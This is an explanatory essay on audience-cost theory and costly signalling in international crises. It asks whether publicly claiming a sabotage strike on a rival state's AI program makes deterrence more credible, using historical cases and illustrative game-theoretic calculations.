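# Audience costs and publicly claimed attacks: does owning a strike on a rival's AI program make deterrence more credible?

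## What a public claim adds to an attack

An audience cost is the extra political damage a leader suffers by making a public threat or commitment and then backing down, compared with never having made it. A president who warns a neighbor not to cross a border, and then does nothing when its troops cross, may lose votes, support in the legislature or the trust of the generals. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s that audience costs can be useful, because a rival who can see that the president would suffer for retreating has more reason to believe the warning.

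The same reasoning might apply to a government that has already used force and admits it. Acknowledged force is an attack that the responsible government publicly admits or claims, while unacknowledged force is one that it denies or does not comment on, whether or not others know who did it. The question now arises for AI because of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal for states to deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The targets would be AI programs, meaning the efforts of states or companies to build the most capable AI, including their data centers, chips, power supply and staff. A government that carried out such an attack would have to decide whether to claim it publicly. Claiming it might make the government's next threat more believable, or it might mainly make it harder for both governments to back down.

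### Why a rival may not believe a threat

Deterrence keeps someone from starting an act by making them fear what would follow. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the more active kind of threat, which makes an adversary stop something or undo it. A government that wants to deter can set up its threat and wait, ideally forever, because the adversary has the next move. To compel, it has to move first, set a deadline and specify how much compliance is enough.

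Yielding to a compellent threat is also more conspicuous than yielding to a deterrent one. The Soviet Union could insist that it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it could not pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles anyway. The embarrassment of yielding can make the target less willing to do what the threat demands.

Schelling saw stopping an activity already under way as similar in some ways to compellence, because the target must change what it is doing. This applies to a threat meant to keep a rival from finishing a more powerful AI model, since the rival will usually be building the model already when it receives the threat.

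Either kind of threat depends on credibility, the probability the rival assigns to the government carrying it out. The rival cannot observe the government's resolve, its willingness to fight or strike rather than give way, and cannot learn it by asking. The political scientist James Fearon showed why with a small model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One state decides how much of a disputed good to take, and the other then accepts the loss or goes to war. Before the first state decides, the second announces what it would fight over. If tough announcements made the first state take less, every opponent would make them, including those with no intention of fighting, and the announcements would carry no information. The first state therefore takes the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change.

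In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary wrote that there was sure to be some "blustering" in St. Petersburg. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect on German thinking.

An announcement is informative when it comes with a burden that a less resolved government would not want to bear. Fearon lists five common ways to create such a burden: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating domestic political penalties, known as audience costs, that apply if the announcement proves false. Schelling had described a similar move by a whole country. The US Congress's 1955 resolution on the defense of Formosa, now Taiwan, deepened an American obligation as well as announcing it. Schelling thought such commitments had to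 be rare, since a Congress that passed one for every small territory would make them less credible. Fearon's more troubling warning is that the signals that best reveal resolve often run a real risk of war, so sending them can make war more likely.

### Secrecy before an attack, and statements after it

People often use "covert" for three separate decisions: whether to hide the preparation of an attack, whether to hide who did it, and what to say afterwards. American military and intelligence officials call an operation clandestine if they conceal the planning and execution, and covert if they conceal the sponsor. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, apply the distinction to hacking. Hiding the preparation is nearly a technical necessity, because a victim with advance notice would fix the weakness that the attacker means to exploit. Claiming the attack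 afterwards is a political choice, which a government can make even if it kept the plan secret until the last minute.

An attacker can deny an attack, stay silent, decline to deny it, acknowledge it privately or claim it publicly. China denied any part in the theft of millions of personnel records from the US government in 2014 and 2015. Denial suits an attacker who wants the attack to have an effect but doesn't want credit for it. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* (2018), Perkoski explains that Russia would have gained little from claiming its alleged interference in the 2016 US election, because its aim was to influence events, and uncertainty about who was responsible made a tough American response more difficult.

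One Israeli air raid illustrates most of the other positions. On the night of September 5, 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert, and Israel stayed silent about it. According to a 2012 *New Yorker* article by David Makovsky, carried by the Washington Institute, psychologists who had profiled Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, advised the Israeli military that he might not retaliate if Israel didn't claim the strike, because silence would leave him what officials called a "zone of denial". Syria's news agency reported that air defenses had driven off the intruders, who had dropped some munitions on empty land, and Syria did not strike back.

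Israeli officials still got some credit for the strike. *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that within weeks they would neither confirm nor deny the target, yet the chief of military intelligence announced that the country's deterrence had "been restored". In 2008 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert came closer to an admission. He said in an interview quoted by JTA that there were things he was not prepared to talk about, but that to the best of his knowledge Syrian nuclear weapons did not threaten Israelis.

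It is less clear whether Israel also sent a private warning. The Jerusalem Post's opinion article *An attack on a Syrian reactor* says Olmert reportedly asked Turkey's prime minister to tell Assad not to build another plant. Makovsky's account of the Turkish contact includes a briefing on the raid and a request to sound out Syria about peace talks, but no such warning. Israel did not publicly claim the raid until March 2018, more than ten years later. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018) reported that the army's chief of staff then described the raid as "the future message to our enemies".

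Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to claim credit mainly when they need the target to comply with something. A government that wants to keep spying on a rival has no reason to reveal itself, but one that wants to coerce a rival does, because a past attack proves that it has the means for another. A public claim spreads the attacker's reputation most widely because it reaches bystanders as well as the victim. A private claim lets the victim concede without losing face, but outsiders can't tell whether the victim is only pretending not to know the attacker, or whether it conceded or changed its mind. Successful private coercion will therefore tend to be missing from the evidence, which is a reason to be less confident that public claims work better.

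Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, argue that states are not limited to claiming or denying an attack. States accused of hacking typically refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", which sounds like a denial but leaves open the possibility that they were responsible. Brown and Fazal argue that by remaining a suspect, a state can shape its rivals' view of its capability and resolve without the danger of escalation that an open admission brings. The Israeli intelligence chief's remark is consistent with this argument, though it is the attacker's own judgment of whether deterrence had worked.

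If this is right, ambiguity about who attacked already provides much of what a public claim is supposed to provide. A rival who is fairly sure who the attacker was has learned most of what there is to learn about the attacker's means. But ambiguity cannot easily provide a commitment, because a leader who has admitted nothing has made no public statement to go back on.

### The morning after

In an invented case, a government disables the largest data center in a rival's AI program overnight. Its drones wreck the cooling plant and halt the training of a new model, but kill nobody. Repairs will take perhaps five months. At nine in the morning, the government's spokesman has to speak to reporters.

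If the leader tells voters only that "we did it," he commits his government to very little. The cooling plant is already wrecked, so he can't back out of wrecking it. Audience costs are the penalties a leader faces for retreating from a commitment, and a statement that only describes a past attack makes no commitment. The statement may lead to legal claims or reprisals, but those are consequences of the attack and of admitting it, not audience costs.

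Schelling makes a matching distinction between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same 1966 book. Brute force takes or destroys what it can reach and needs no cooperation. Violence coerces only when the victim can anticipate it and avoid it by giving way. The raid delayed the program by five months through brute force. For a longer delay, the government needs the rival to decide against rebuilding, and only the threat of further damage can influence that decision.

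The spokesman might add a promise that the government will strike again if the rival rebuilds, or that it will answer any retaliation with something worse. The leader could later break such a promise.

If a leader promises to strike again should the rival rebuild, the rival will rebuild in small steps. It may replace a pump, then a transformer, then move half the chips to another site. Schelling describes how an adversary can wear down a commitment in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. If the promise is vague, the leader can avoid acting on it, and the rival will expect him to do so. A precise promise removes that option, but it also lets any journalist check whether the rival has complied. Schelling also notes that a demand for lasting good behavior requires a threat that the government can repeat, unless it holds some pledge or hostage. By the fifth month the rival may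 have moved air defenses to the site and put the new cooling plant underground. The leader must then attack a harder target or go back on his word. He could have let the matter drop if he had not made the promise, but now he may reach lock-in, the state in which public commitment has made backing down worse for a leader than fighting on.

Governments seldom separate admitting an attack from promising another as clearly as in the invented case. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, it said in a statement circulated by the United Nations that it had timed the raid for a Sunday in the hope that foreign experts would be away. In the same statement, Israel declared that it would "under no circumstances" allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. According to the UN Security Council's record, Ireland's delegate observed that Israel had acknowledged the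 attack, justified it as self-defense, and was also claiming "a right to act similarly in future". A justification often implies a rule for future cases. If the spokesman in the invented case explains that no country may be allowed to build such a system, he comes close to promising another strike.

The United States made the promise more bluntly. In June 2025, days after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, a reporter asked President Trump whether he would attack again if Iran rebuilt its enrichment program. "Sure," he said, according to The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Threatens To Strike Iran Again*. That December he threatened to act "immediately" if Iran took steps to rebuild, according to *Trump Threatens New Military Action Against Iran* (Davenport, 2026). DW reported at the time that American agencies estimated the June strikes had delayed Iran by a few months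 to two years, so Trump could soon have to decide whether to keep his promise. By July 2026 he was calling a later ceasefire over and warning of more strikes, according to *‘We’ll probably hit them hard again’* (Gambrell and Kim, 2026). None of this establishes that he felt pressure to follow through on his earlier statements, since a president who wanted to strike Iran could have done so without having promised it.

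A completed strike is evidence, independent of any promise, that the government was willing to use force once. Scholars disagree about how much that evidence is worth. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in the 2016 book *Cheap Threats* that drones, contractors and precision air power have made force so cheap for the United States that threatening it no longer signals strong motivation. Sechser's review of the book, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objects that if force is cheap, adversaries should have no reason to doubt that Washington would use it. Chamberlain counts 55% of American compellent threats as successes during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but from only 19 cases, and when Sechser reclassifies three of them the Cold War figure drops to 27%. In Sechser's reading, adversaries rightly doubted that the United States was willing to go on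 to a long and costly ground war.

Sechser's point also applies to a strike on a data center. A single night of drone strikes is fair evidence that the government would do it again, which supports a threat to strike if the rival rebuilds, as long as the site stays poorly defended. It is poor evidence that the government would endure months of retaliation, so if a public commitment adds any credibility, it should add the most there.

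### Who hears the claim

A state that publicly claims an attack cannot choose who hears the claim. It can embarrass allies, who may have lent intelligence or airspace. Israeli jets crossed Turkish territory in 2007, and a former aide told Reuters, in a report carried by The Forward, that Olmert feared for Israel's close military ties with Turkey. For third states with programs of their own, the claim may be a warning or, as for Ireland in 1981, a worrying precedent.

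A public claim reaches the rival's voters, generals and party bosses as well as its leader. An analyst who was living in Damascus in 2007 told Makovsky that people there believed the official story, and Assad faced no public demand to avenge a reactor that he said did not exist. If Israel had openly claimed the strike, Syrians could have doubted that story and demanded retaliation.

The leader's audience at home includes voters and elites, and the elites may know about an attack that the public does not. Olmert's ministers, for example, signed vows of secrecy before they voted on the Syrian raid. If he had promised them a second strike and broken his word, they might well have punished him, but Assad could not have factored in a risk he couldn't see. An audience cost makes a threat more credible only if people at home can punish the leader and the rival knows that they can.

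## How tying hands works in theory

In the 1950s Thomas Schelling proposed that a government can make its threats more believable by making it harder for itself to back down, which is now known as tying hands. Summarizing the idea, the political scientist Dan Reiter writes that states make their commitments more credible when going back on them becomes impossible or excessively damaging. A government ties its hands by creating a penalty that it suffers only if it breaks its commitment.

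The extreme form of tying hands is to remove one's own means of retreat. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, recounts how Hernán Cortés, hearing talk of a return to Cuba, had his men run nine of his twelve ships aground and strip them, which left the men little choice but to follow him into Mexico. Before a sea battle in 1185, the Japanese commander Minamoto no Yoshitsune refused to fit his boats with "reverse oars" because boats that were easier to maneuver would also be easier to flee in. An enemy who sees such a step knows it can avoid a battle only by withdrawing, but if it doesn't notice, it may blunder into a battle that neither side wanted. Governments seem to avoid the tactic. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied a set of historical crises and found no unambiguous case of it. Slantchev thinks leaders want to keep the final decision about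 war for themselves.

In Schelling's milder alternative, a government can still retreat, but it arranges in advance to suffer a penalty if it fails to act. Audience costs are one such penalty, and the models below show what follows if leaders can create them.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a "war of attrition", a contest that lasts until one side gives up or attacks. Two leaders want the same prize, such as a strip of territory. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, which in the model means keeping the public confrontation going. If either attacks, both end up in a war that leaves them worse off than if they had never entered the dispute. If one backs down, that leader suffers an audience cost that has been growing since the confrontation began,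 and the other takes the prize without suffering any audience cost.

Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 10 to each leader and war costs each of them 20. Leader A's audience cost rises by 2 a week and leader B's by 1. A reaches lock-in after ten weeks, when it would lose 20 by backing down, as much as by going to war, and from then on it prefers war. B reaches lock-in only after twenty weeks. If both leaders knew all of this, B would see that A will never back down after week ten and that waiting until then would only raise B's own audience cost. B would therefore give way on the first day, and A would take the prize without a fight. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) works through this case in general form.

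In Fearon's model, as in a real crisis, leaders don't know exactly how damaging war would be for their rival. Each knows this for their own side, but knows only the range of possibilities for the other. A leader who dreads war has reason to back down early, while doing so causes little political damage, whereas one who finds war tolerable can stay in. Each further week that the rival stays in is therefore evidence of its resolve. A tough speech on the first day reveals little, since almost any leader could make it and withdraw it with little damage, but after eight weeks a leader who meant to back down all along would face large audience costs. If both leaders remain after passing their lock-in points, each knows that the other will not retreat, and attacking becomes rational.

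The process also changes what the leaders want. A leader who would have conceded on the first day if he had known how determined his rival was may prefer war by week ten. Slantchev sees something like this in India's border dispute with China. In 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had to disclose his correspondence with Beijing to parliament. He had presented the dispute as a matter of national honor, and he repeatedly gave false assurances that the army was ready to throw the Chinese out. When he then invited China's premier for talks, critics accused him of appeasement. In Slantchev's account, the Chinese leaders believed that Nehru could no longer negotiate. His commitment was credible, but it led China to attack in October 1962, starting a war he knew India could not win.

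The 1994 model surprised many readers by implying that, once a crisis has begun, the visible balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience, and therefore greater audience costs, is always less likely to retreat. Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage, because their leaders answer to voters. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that nothing in the model links the type of government to the size of the cost, and Fearon himself called the link a "plausible working hypothesis".

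A greater ability to create audience costs does not always help, either. Özyurt keeps the structure of the game but assumes that some leaders are stubborn and will never back down, for reasons unrelated to the prize or the cost of war. For example, such a leader may be convinced that no one at home would ratify a retreat. The other leaders are flexible but may pretend to be stubborn for a while.

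In this version, if A and B each think there is a 20% chance that the other is stubborn, B gives way at once with a probability of 40%, and A never does. A's faster-growing audience cost is an advantage, as in the original model. If the chance is 50%, the advantage passes to B, and A gives way at once with a probability of 25% while B never does. This happens because A's audience cost grows twice as fast as B's, so a flexible A will wait only if B seems likely to quit soon. If B holds out, A concludes within a few weeks that B must be stubborn. With these numbers, the advantage switches to B when the chance of stubbornness passes one in three. In general, it switches when the odds of stubbornness exceed the value of the prize divided by the cost of war.

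In Özyurt's model, a higher level of audience costs always helps a leader, but faster growth in those costs may not. A rival that regards its AI program as vital will probably look stubborn from the start, so a leader who confronts it with a new public vow every week may be putting most of the pressure on himself.

### An illustrative second strike

In these models, both sides commit themselves publicly during a long crisis. A one-sided example is simpler and closer to the situation just after the hypothetical raid on a data center, when one government has struck and its rival is deciding whether to rebuild. All the numbers are illustrative.

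Let w be the value to the striker's leader of striking again, compared with letting the matter go. The rival doesn't know w. It knows only that w lies somewhere between −80 and 20, with every value equally likely. Most leaders in that range would rather let the matter go. Let a be the audience cost of having promised a second strike and then not carrying it out. The leader strikes if w is greater than −a, because striking is then better than breaking the promise. The probability of a second strike is therefore

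q = (20 + a) / 100.

The rival gains 10 if it rebuilds unopposed and loses 15 if the striker hits it again. If q is the probability of a second strike, the rival's expected gain from rebuilding is 10(1 − q) − 15q, or 10 − 25q, so it rebuilds only if q is below 0.4.

With no promise, a is 0 and q is 0.2. The rival expects to gain 5 by rebuilding, so it rebuilds. If the leader has made a promise and would lose 30 by breaking it, a is 30 and q rises to 0.5. The rival now expects to lose 2.5 by rebuilding, so it doesn't rebuild, and the leader never has to act on the promise or suffer the loss from breaking it.

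A weaker promise does harm. Suppose voters care only a little, so that a is 10. Then q is 0.3, which is still too low to deter, and the rival rebuilds. But leaders whose w lies between −10 and 0, who would not have struck again if they had said nothing, now strike to avoid embarrassment. This makes a second strike 50% more likely. With these numbers, any audience cost between 0 and 20 raises the risk of a second strike without deterring the rival.

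So far every leader has made the promise, but in practice each one chooses whether to, and the rival can learn from the choice. Suppose the leaders who would strike anyway, those with w above 0, see no need to promise and stay silent. Those who do promise then have a w between −80 and 0. With an audience cost of 30, only those with w above −30 would strike, so q is 0.375 and the rival rebuilds, even though the same promise and audience cost deterred it when every leader made the promise. If instead only leaders who would follow through make the promise, a rival who hears it can be certain of a second strike. A rival who hears no promise may conclude that it can rebuild safely.

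Which leaders make the promise depends on how likely the rival is to rebuild anyway. If every rival gave way, no leader would have to act on the promise, so even one with a w of −80 would make it. But suppose that 60% of rivals value the program so much that they would rebuild even if an attack were certain, that the striker can't tell which kind he faces, and that successful deterrence is worth 30 to him. A leader who would not follow through then has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of incurring the audience cost of 30. On average he loses 6, so he stays silent. A leader who would follow through expects 12 + 0.6w, which is positive if w is above −20. Only leaders with a w above −20 therefore make the promise, and all of them would follow through.

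| | No leader can promise | Leaders choose whether to promise |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who promise | none | 40% |
| Rival decides not to rebuild | never | 16% of cases |
| Second strike | 20% of cases | 24% of cases |
| Second strike by a leader who would rather have let the matter go | never | 12% of cases |
| Striker's average gain | 2 | 4.8 |

The striker's average gain more than doubles when it can promise a second strike, and nobody bluffs. Second strikes also become more common, and half of them come from leaders who attack only because they said they would.

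### Tying hands compared with sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, derived the same pattern in a more general model that compares tying hands with sinking costs. In both versions of the game, a leader first chooses how large a signal of resolve to send. The rival then resists or gives way, and if it resists, the leader fights or backs down. A leader who ties his hands incurs a cost only if he backs down, whereas one who sinks costs incurs it when he sends the signal and cannot recover it whatever happens next. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two further kinds of signal.

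The timing matters because a sunk cost does not change the leader's final choice. If the leader in the example burned 30 units of money instead of making a promise, he would lose it whether or not he struck again, so he would still strike only if w were above 0. If every leader had to burn the money, q would stay at 0.2 and the rival would rebuild. Sinking costs can therefore only inform the rival, and only if less determined leaders refuse to pay. Tying hands can inform the rival too, but it also makes some previously unwilling leaders willing to fight.

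In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either signal. They send one strong enough to show that they are resolved, or they send none. Slantchev explains why. With tied hands, a resolved leader can raise his audience cost as high as he likes because he doesn't expect ever to incur it. An unresolved leader who copied him would always risk incurring it, since some rivals are resolved too and will resist whatever he does. The resolved leader can therefore raise the cost until copying him isn't worth the risk. With sunk costs, a resolved leader spends just enough that nobody unwilling to fight would spend the same, because spending less would leave the rival in doubt.

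Fearon's other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. They do better because they lose nothing if the threat works, whereas a leader who sinks costs bears them even when the rival gives way at once. This also makes more leaders willing to threaten. With either method, the rival resists only if it is prepared to fight, so each threat is equally likely to end in war, and tying hands leads to more wars because it leads to more threats. In Slantchev's comparison, sinking costs is the safer way to signal.

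Fearon acknowledged that leaders do bluff in real crises, and he left it as a puzzle why the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't always hold. One possible reason is that leaders can't raise audience costs high enough. For a threat of war, the political damage from backing down has to become worse for the leader than the war itself. Slantchev calls that assumption "heroic" when the damage is to something as vague as national honor and the alternative is mass death and destruction. A second strike on a poorly defended data center is a much smaller undertaking than a war, so a moderate audience cost might be enough to commit a leader to it, though probably not to months of retaliation and counter-retaliation.

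The penalty also has to apply only to backing down. Slantchev cites research by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans showing that leaders who lose office after losing a war fare much worse than leaders who lose it without fighting. Some audiences also dislike escalation. In the fall of 1990, after polls showed that most Americans opposed doubling the US force in Saudi Arabia, President George H. W. Bush publicly offered direct talks with Iraq, and Saddam Hussein took the offer as a sign of weak resolve. In the data center example, suppose voters would penalize the leader 30 for breaking his promise but also 15 for a second strike. Only the difference of 15 pushes him toward striking, so q is 0.35 and the rival rebuilds.

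None of these models explains why voters would punish a leader for backing down, particularly one who has just kept them out of a war. Özyurt lists several explanations from other scholars, including that a retreat may reveal incompetence, violate national honor, or damage the credibility of the leader's later statements. Slantchev describes the 1994 theory as an argument that escalation can commit a leader and persuade his rival if backing down carries an extra penalty, if that penalty rises as the crisis goes on, and if it can grow until war is preferable. He adds two less obvious conditions. The leader must have no other means of coercion, and his threat must not make conceding worse for the rival, though a public threat may well do that if the rival has an audience of its own.

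### Mobilizing troops

Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that Fearon treats military preparations mainly as a way to sink costs. A government never gets back the money it spends calling up reservists and moving divisions, but it mobilizes mainly to improve its chances of winning. A leader who is more likely to win has more reason to fight. Mobilization therefore also ties a leader's hands, but it does so by making war more attractive, rather than by making retreat less attractive as an audience cost would.

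In Slantchev's model, two states mobilize in turn over a piece of territory. If neither attack nor defense has an advantage, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined forces. Suppose a leader values the territory at 90 and expects to lose 50 by fighting. Against an equal force he has an even chance, so war is worth 45 − 50, or −5, and he would rather back down. If he doubles his force, his chance rises to two in three and war is worth 60 − 50, or 10. He has paid for the extra troops whether or not he fights, so he would now fight. He has committed himself without saying anything to the voters, and a dictator could do the same, which weakens the argument that democracies are especially able to make believable threats.

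A signal that both sinks costs and ties hands also makes bluffing possible again in equilibrium, as Slantchev reports in the published version of *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005). A likely reason is that troops are expensive for resolved leaders and bluffers alike. A resolved leader can raise his audience cost without limit because he never expects to incur it, but he has to pay for every division he mobilizes, so he may stop at a level that a bluffer can match. The rival can also respond by mobilizing more troops, whereas it can do little to stop a leader from making speeches.

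Slantchev also finds that two states can go to war even when neither has misjudged the other. They start out uncertain about each other and mobilize. Each ends up with enough troops to prefer fighting to backing down, but too few to make the other back down. They then fight, even though by that point they may understand each other perfectly. Mobilization locks them in without any audience, so public silence would not prevent it.

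### What a completed, claimed strike does

A strike that has already happened is mostly a sunk cost. The government has used up drones, exposed intelligence sources and risked reprisals, and it recovers none of this if it later lets the rival rebuild. But the strike can inform the rival. In the example, suppose the rival reasons that no leader with a w below −20 would have launched the first raid. The remaining leaders range from −20 to 20, and half of them would strike again without having promised anything. So q is 0.5, the same credibility as the promise with an audience cost of 30, and no leader is under pressure to attack against his own judgment. This works without a public claim, as long as the rival knows who struck.

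A public admission that promises nothing leaves the audience cost, a, at 0. It may still carry sunk costs, such as legal claims or the anger of allies, and these could signal resolve to the rival if a less determined government would have stayed silent to avoid them.

Only a promise to strike again would tie the leader's hands. A strike, like a mobilization, can change the value of further fighting, and this affects how well the promise works. If the drones also wrecked the site's air defenses, a second raid would be easier and w would be higher. But the rival may fortify the site before a second raid. Suppose this lowers w by 20 for every leader, so the range runs from −100 to 0. No leader now wants to strike again for its own sake. With the same audience cost of 30, q falls to 0.3, and the rival rebuilds. In 30 cases out of 100, the leader then attacks the harder target anyway, each time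 only because he promised to.

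## When the rival's leader also has an audience

So far in the worked example, only the striker's leader has had to worry about people at home, and the rival could leave the site in ruins without embarrassment. But the rival's leader may also have an audience, and it could ask why he is letting a foreign government decide what the country builds.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) formally models a crisis in which both leaders face domestic audiences. Earlier models implied that leaders have to threaten in public, because they cannot tie their hands in private. In Kurizaki's model, a private threat is less credible but easier to obey, because a leader who gives way in secret avoids the political consequences at home. A private threat that the target only partly believes can therefore be as effective as a public one that it fully believes.

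### The Alaska boundary

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, whose foreign relations Britain still handled. After a gold rush began near the Klondike River in the late 1890s, Canada claimed inlets that would have given it a route to the sea. The United States had regarded the land as American since buying Alaska in 1867. President Theodore Roosevelt thought the claim was an outrage but also wanted Britain as a friend, according to Milestone Documents' *Theodore Roosevelt*, a commentary on one of his letters. In March 1902 he sent troops to the area "as quietly and unostentatiously as possible".

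Roosevelt gave up an easy political gain by keeping quiet. In May 1902 a British diplomat in Washington passed on a story that the president had told two senators he would occupy the territory if trouble arose there. One of them supposedly replied that Roosevelt could be sure of his party's next nomination if he said so from the White House steps.

In January 1903 the two governments agreed to put the question to a commission of three Americans, two Canadians and one Briton, so the Americans could block any ruling they disliked. Roosevelt then told the British government privately what he would accept, using intermediaries who included the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He would not let Canada reach deep water, but he saw "room for argument" about some islands. That September, he wrote to the American diplomat Henry White that if the commission deadlocked, he would treat the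 territory as American and forbid all further negotiations (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Henry White*, 1903). The dispute was settled in October, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Alaska Border Dispute*. The United States kept the coast, and Canada got the two largest of the four islands.

Canadians could see that they had lost, and they protested, but they could not see the threat as easily. A ruling by a panel of jurists is less humiliating to accept than an ultimatum, and Canada's prime minister, Wilfrid Laurier, was sensitive to such distinctions. When he was privately ready to take money instead of land, he avoided the word "financial" because he feared an outcry.

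The case fits Kurizaki's argument but is a weak test of it. Britain's foreign secretary already wanted the dispute settled and cared more about American friendship than about Canada's claim. Britain might therefore also have given way to a public threat, or to patient diplomacy with no threat.

### Adding the rival's audience to the example

Let d be the price that the rival's leader pays at home for visibly giving in. It covers more than an audience cost, because he may pay it without ever having promised to rebuild. If he leaves the site in ruins, he now loses d instead of nothing. He therefore rebuilds if 10 − 25q is greater than −d, which means that he rebuilds if

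q < (10 + d) / 25.

Suppose d is 5, and the striker's leader claims the raid and publicly promises another, with an audience cost of 30. As before, the promise raises the chance of a second strike from 0.2 to 0.5, but the rival now gives in only if that chance is at least 0.6. Its leader expects to lose 2.5 by rebuilding and 5 by giving in, so he rebuilds. The claim therefore fails to deter him and makes a second strike more likely.

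To deter this rival, the striker's leader needs an audience cost of 40, which raises q to 0.6. Each additional point of d requires 4 more points of audience cost. If d is above 15, no promise is enough, because giving in would hurt the rival's leader more than a second strike that was sure to come. His position then resembles lock-in, except that it results from the striker's public statement rather than his own. Such numbers are not absurd, since Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, estimate that audience costs can be large enough to make war preferable to conceding.

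Now suppose the striker's leader makes the same promise only in private, through an envoy. Breaking it would still do him some harm, because his ministers and generals know about it and the rival's leader would take his next message less seriously. Put this penalty at 25, and assume the rival knows about it. Then q is 0.45. Since the public in the rival's country has heard no threat, d is 0 and the rival gives way if q is at least 0.4. The private promise therefore deters, even though it is less credible than the public one that failed.

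| | Penalty for breaking the promise (a) | Rival's price for giving in (d) | Chance of a second strike if the rival rebuilds (q) | Chance needed to deter | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim and no promise | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | rebuilds |
| Public claim and promise | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | rebuilds |
| Public claim and stronger promise | 40 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | gives way |
| Private promise | 25 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.4 | gives way |

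In general, a promise deters when the rival expects to lose at least as much by rebuilding as its leader would lose at home by giving in. Making a private promise public raises both losses. It makes a strike more likely, which raises the expected loss from rebuilding by the added probability multiplied by the difference, for the rival, between rebuilding in peace and losing the site again. It also increases what the leader would lose at home by giving in. Here publicity adds 0.05 to the probability and the difference is 25, so the expected loss from rebuilding rises by 1.25, far less than the 5 that publicity adds to the leader's loss from giving in.

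Publicity may not add much credibility in practice, either. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports an experiment in which US citizens judged how determined a government was to fight, in crises that varied in several respects at once. Public threats were only slightly more effective than private ones. Researchers have studied the size of d separately, through survey experiments on publics that have come under attack.

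The private promise in the table has little margin, because it stops working once d exceeds 1.25. If the rival's leader would lose 5 from exposure, he can tolerate at most a one-in-four chance that people at home will learn why he left the site in ruins. The secret could get out through engineers who talk or commercial satellites that photograph building sites. But he has good reason to help keep it, and the political scientist Austin Carson has found adversaries doing so in past wars.

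Admitting a raid without promising anything can also weaken deterrence. In the previous section's example, a silent first raid could by itself raise q to 0.5, which is enough to deter when d is 0. If the government then admits the raid and d rises to 5, the rival rebuilds. A public promise with an audience cost of only 4 would then restore deterrence, but the government wouldn't have needed it if it had stayed silent.

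### Misjudging the rival, and being outbid by it

A striker who knew d was 5 would not rely on a public promise with an audience cost of only 30. He would wrongly rely on it if he thought d was 0, and powerful governments may be especially prone to this mistake. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser models a target that worries about its reputation because giving way to one aggressor may invite others. A challenger that recognizes this worry can compensate by demanding less or offering a side payment. Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the worry and offer too little.

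A side payment works the same way here as in Sechser's model, although the reputation in that model is not one with voters. With an audience cost of 30 and a d of 5, the rival's leader is 2.5 better off rebuilding. Something else worth 2.5 to him, such as the lifting of an export restriction, would offset that advantage. The islands that Roosevelt conceded may have compensated Britain in the same way.

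The rival's leader can also raise d on purpose, by vowing to have the data center running again within a year. He might do so because, as Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) show in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, a negotiator who would suffer for breaking a public commitment has more leverage. But when both would suffer about equally, each is tempted to commit, and both end up worse off than if neither had. For example, if one leader has promised voters 70% of a disputed territory and the other has promised 50%, any division breaks at least one promise. In a later model, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, find that such competing commitments can lead to war even if neither side is uncertain about the other. They see this as a reason for secret negotiations.

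A public may have reason to punish its leader for sparing it another attack. In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) ask what punishments citizens would choose if they could commit to them before a crisis. In their model, a leader whom citizens will punish more for settling than for fighting holds out for a better offer, so citizens can gain by committing to that punishment. Whether they do depends on what their country already holds and how damaging war would be, and under some conditions they do better to punish a leader for fighting. The model includes only the public of the country that starts the crisis, but the same reasoning could apply to a country deciding whether to rebuild.

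### Sparing a rival that complies

All of this assumes that the rival won't be attacked again if it doesn't rebuild the site. Schelling pointed out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" is useful only if it implies "and if you stop I won't".

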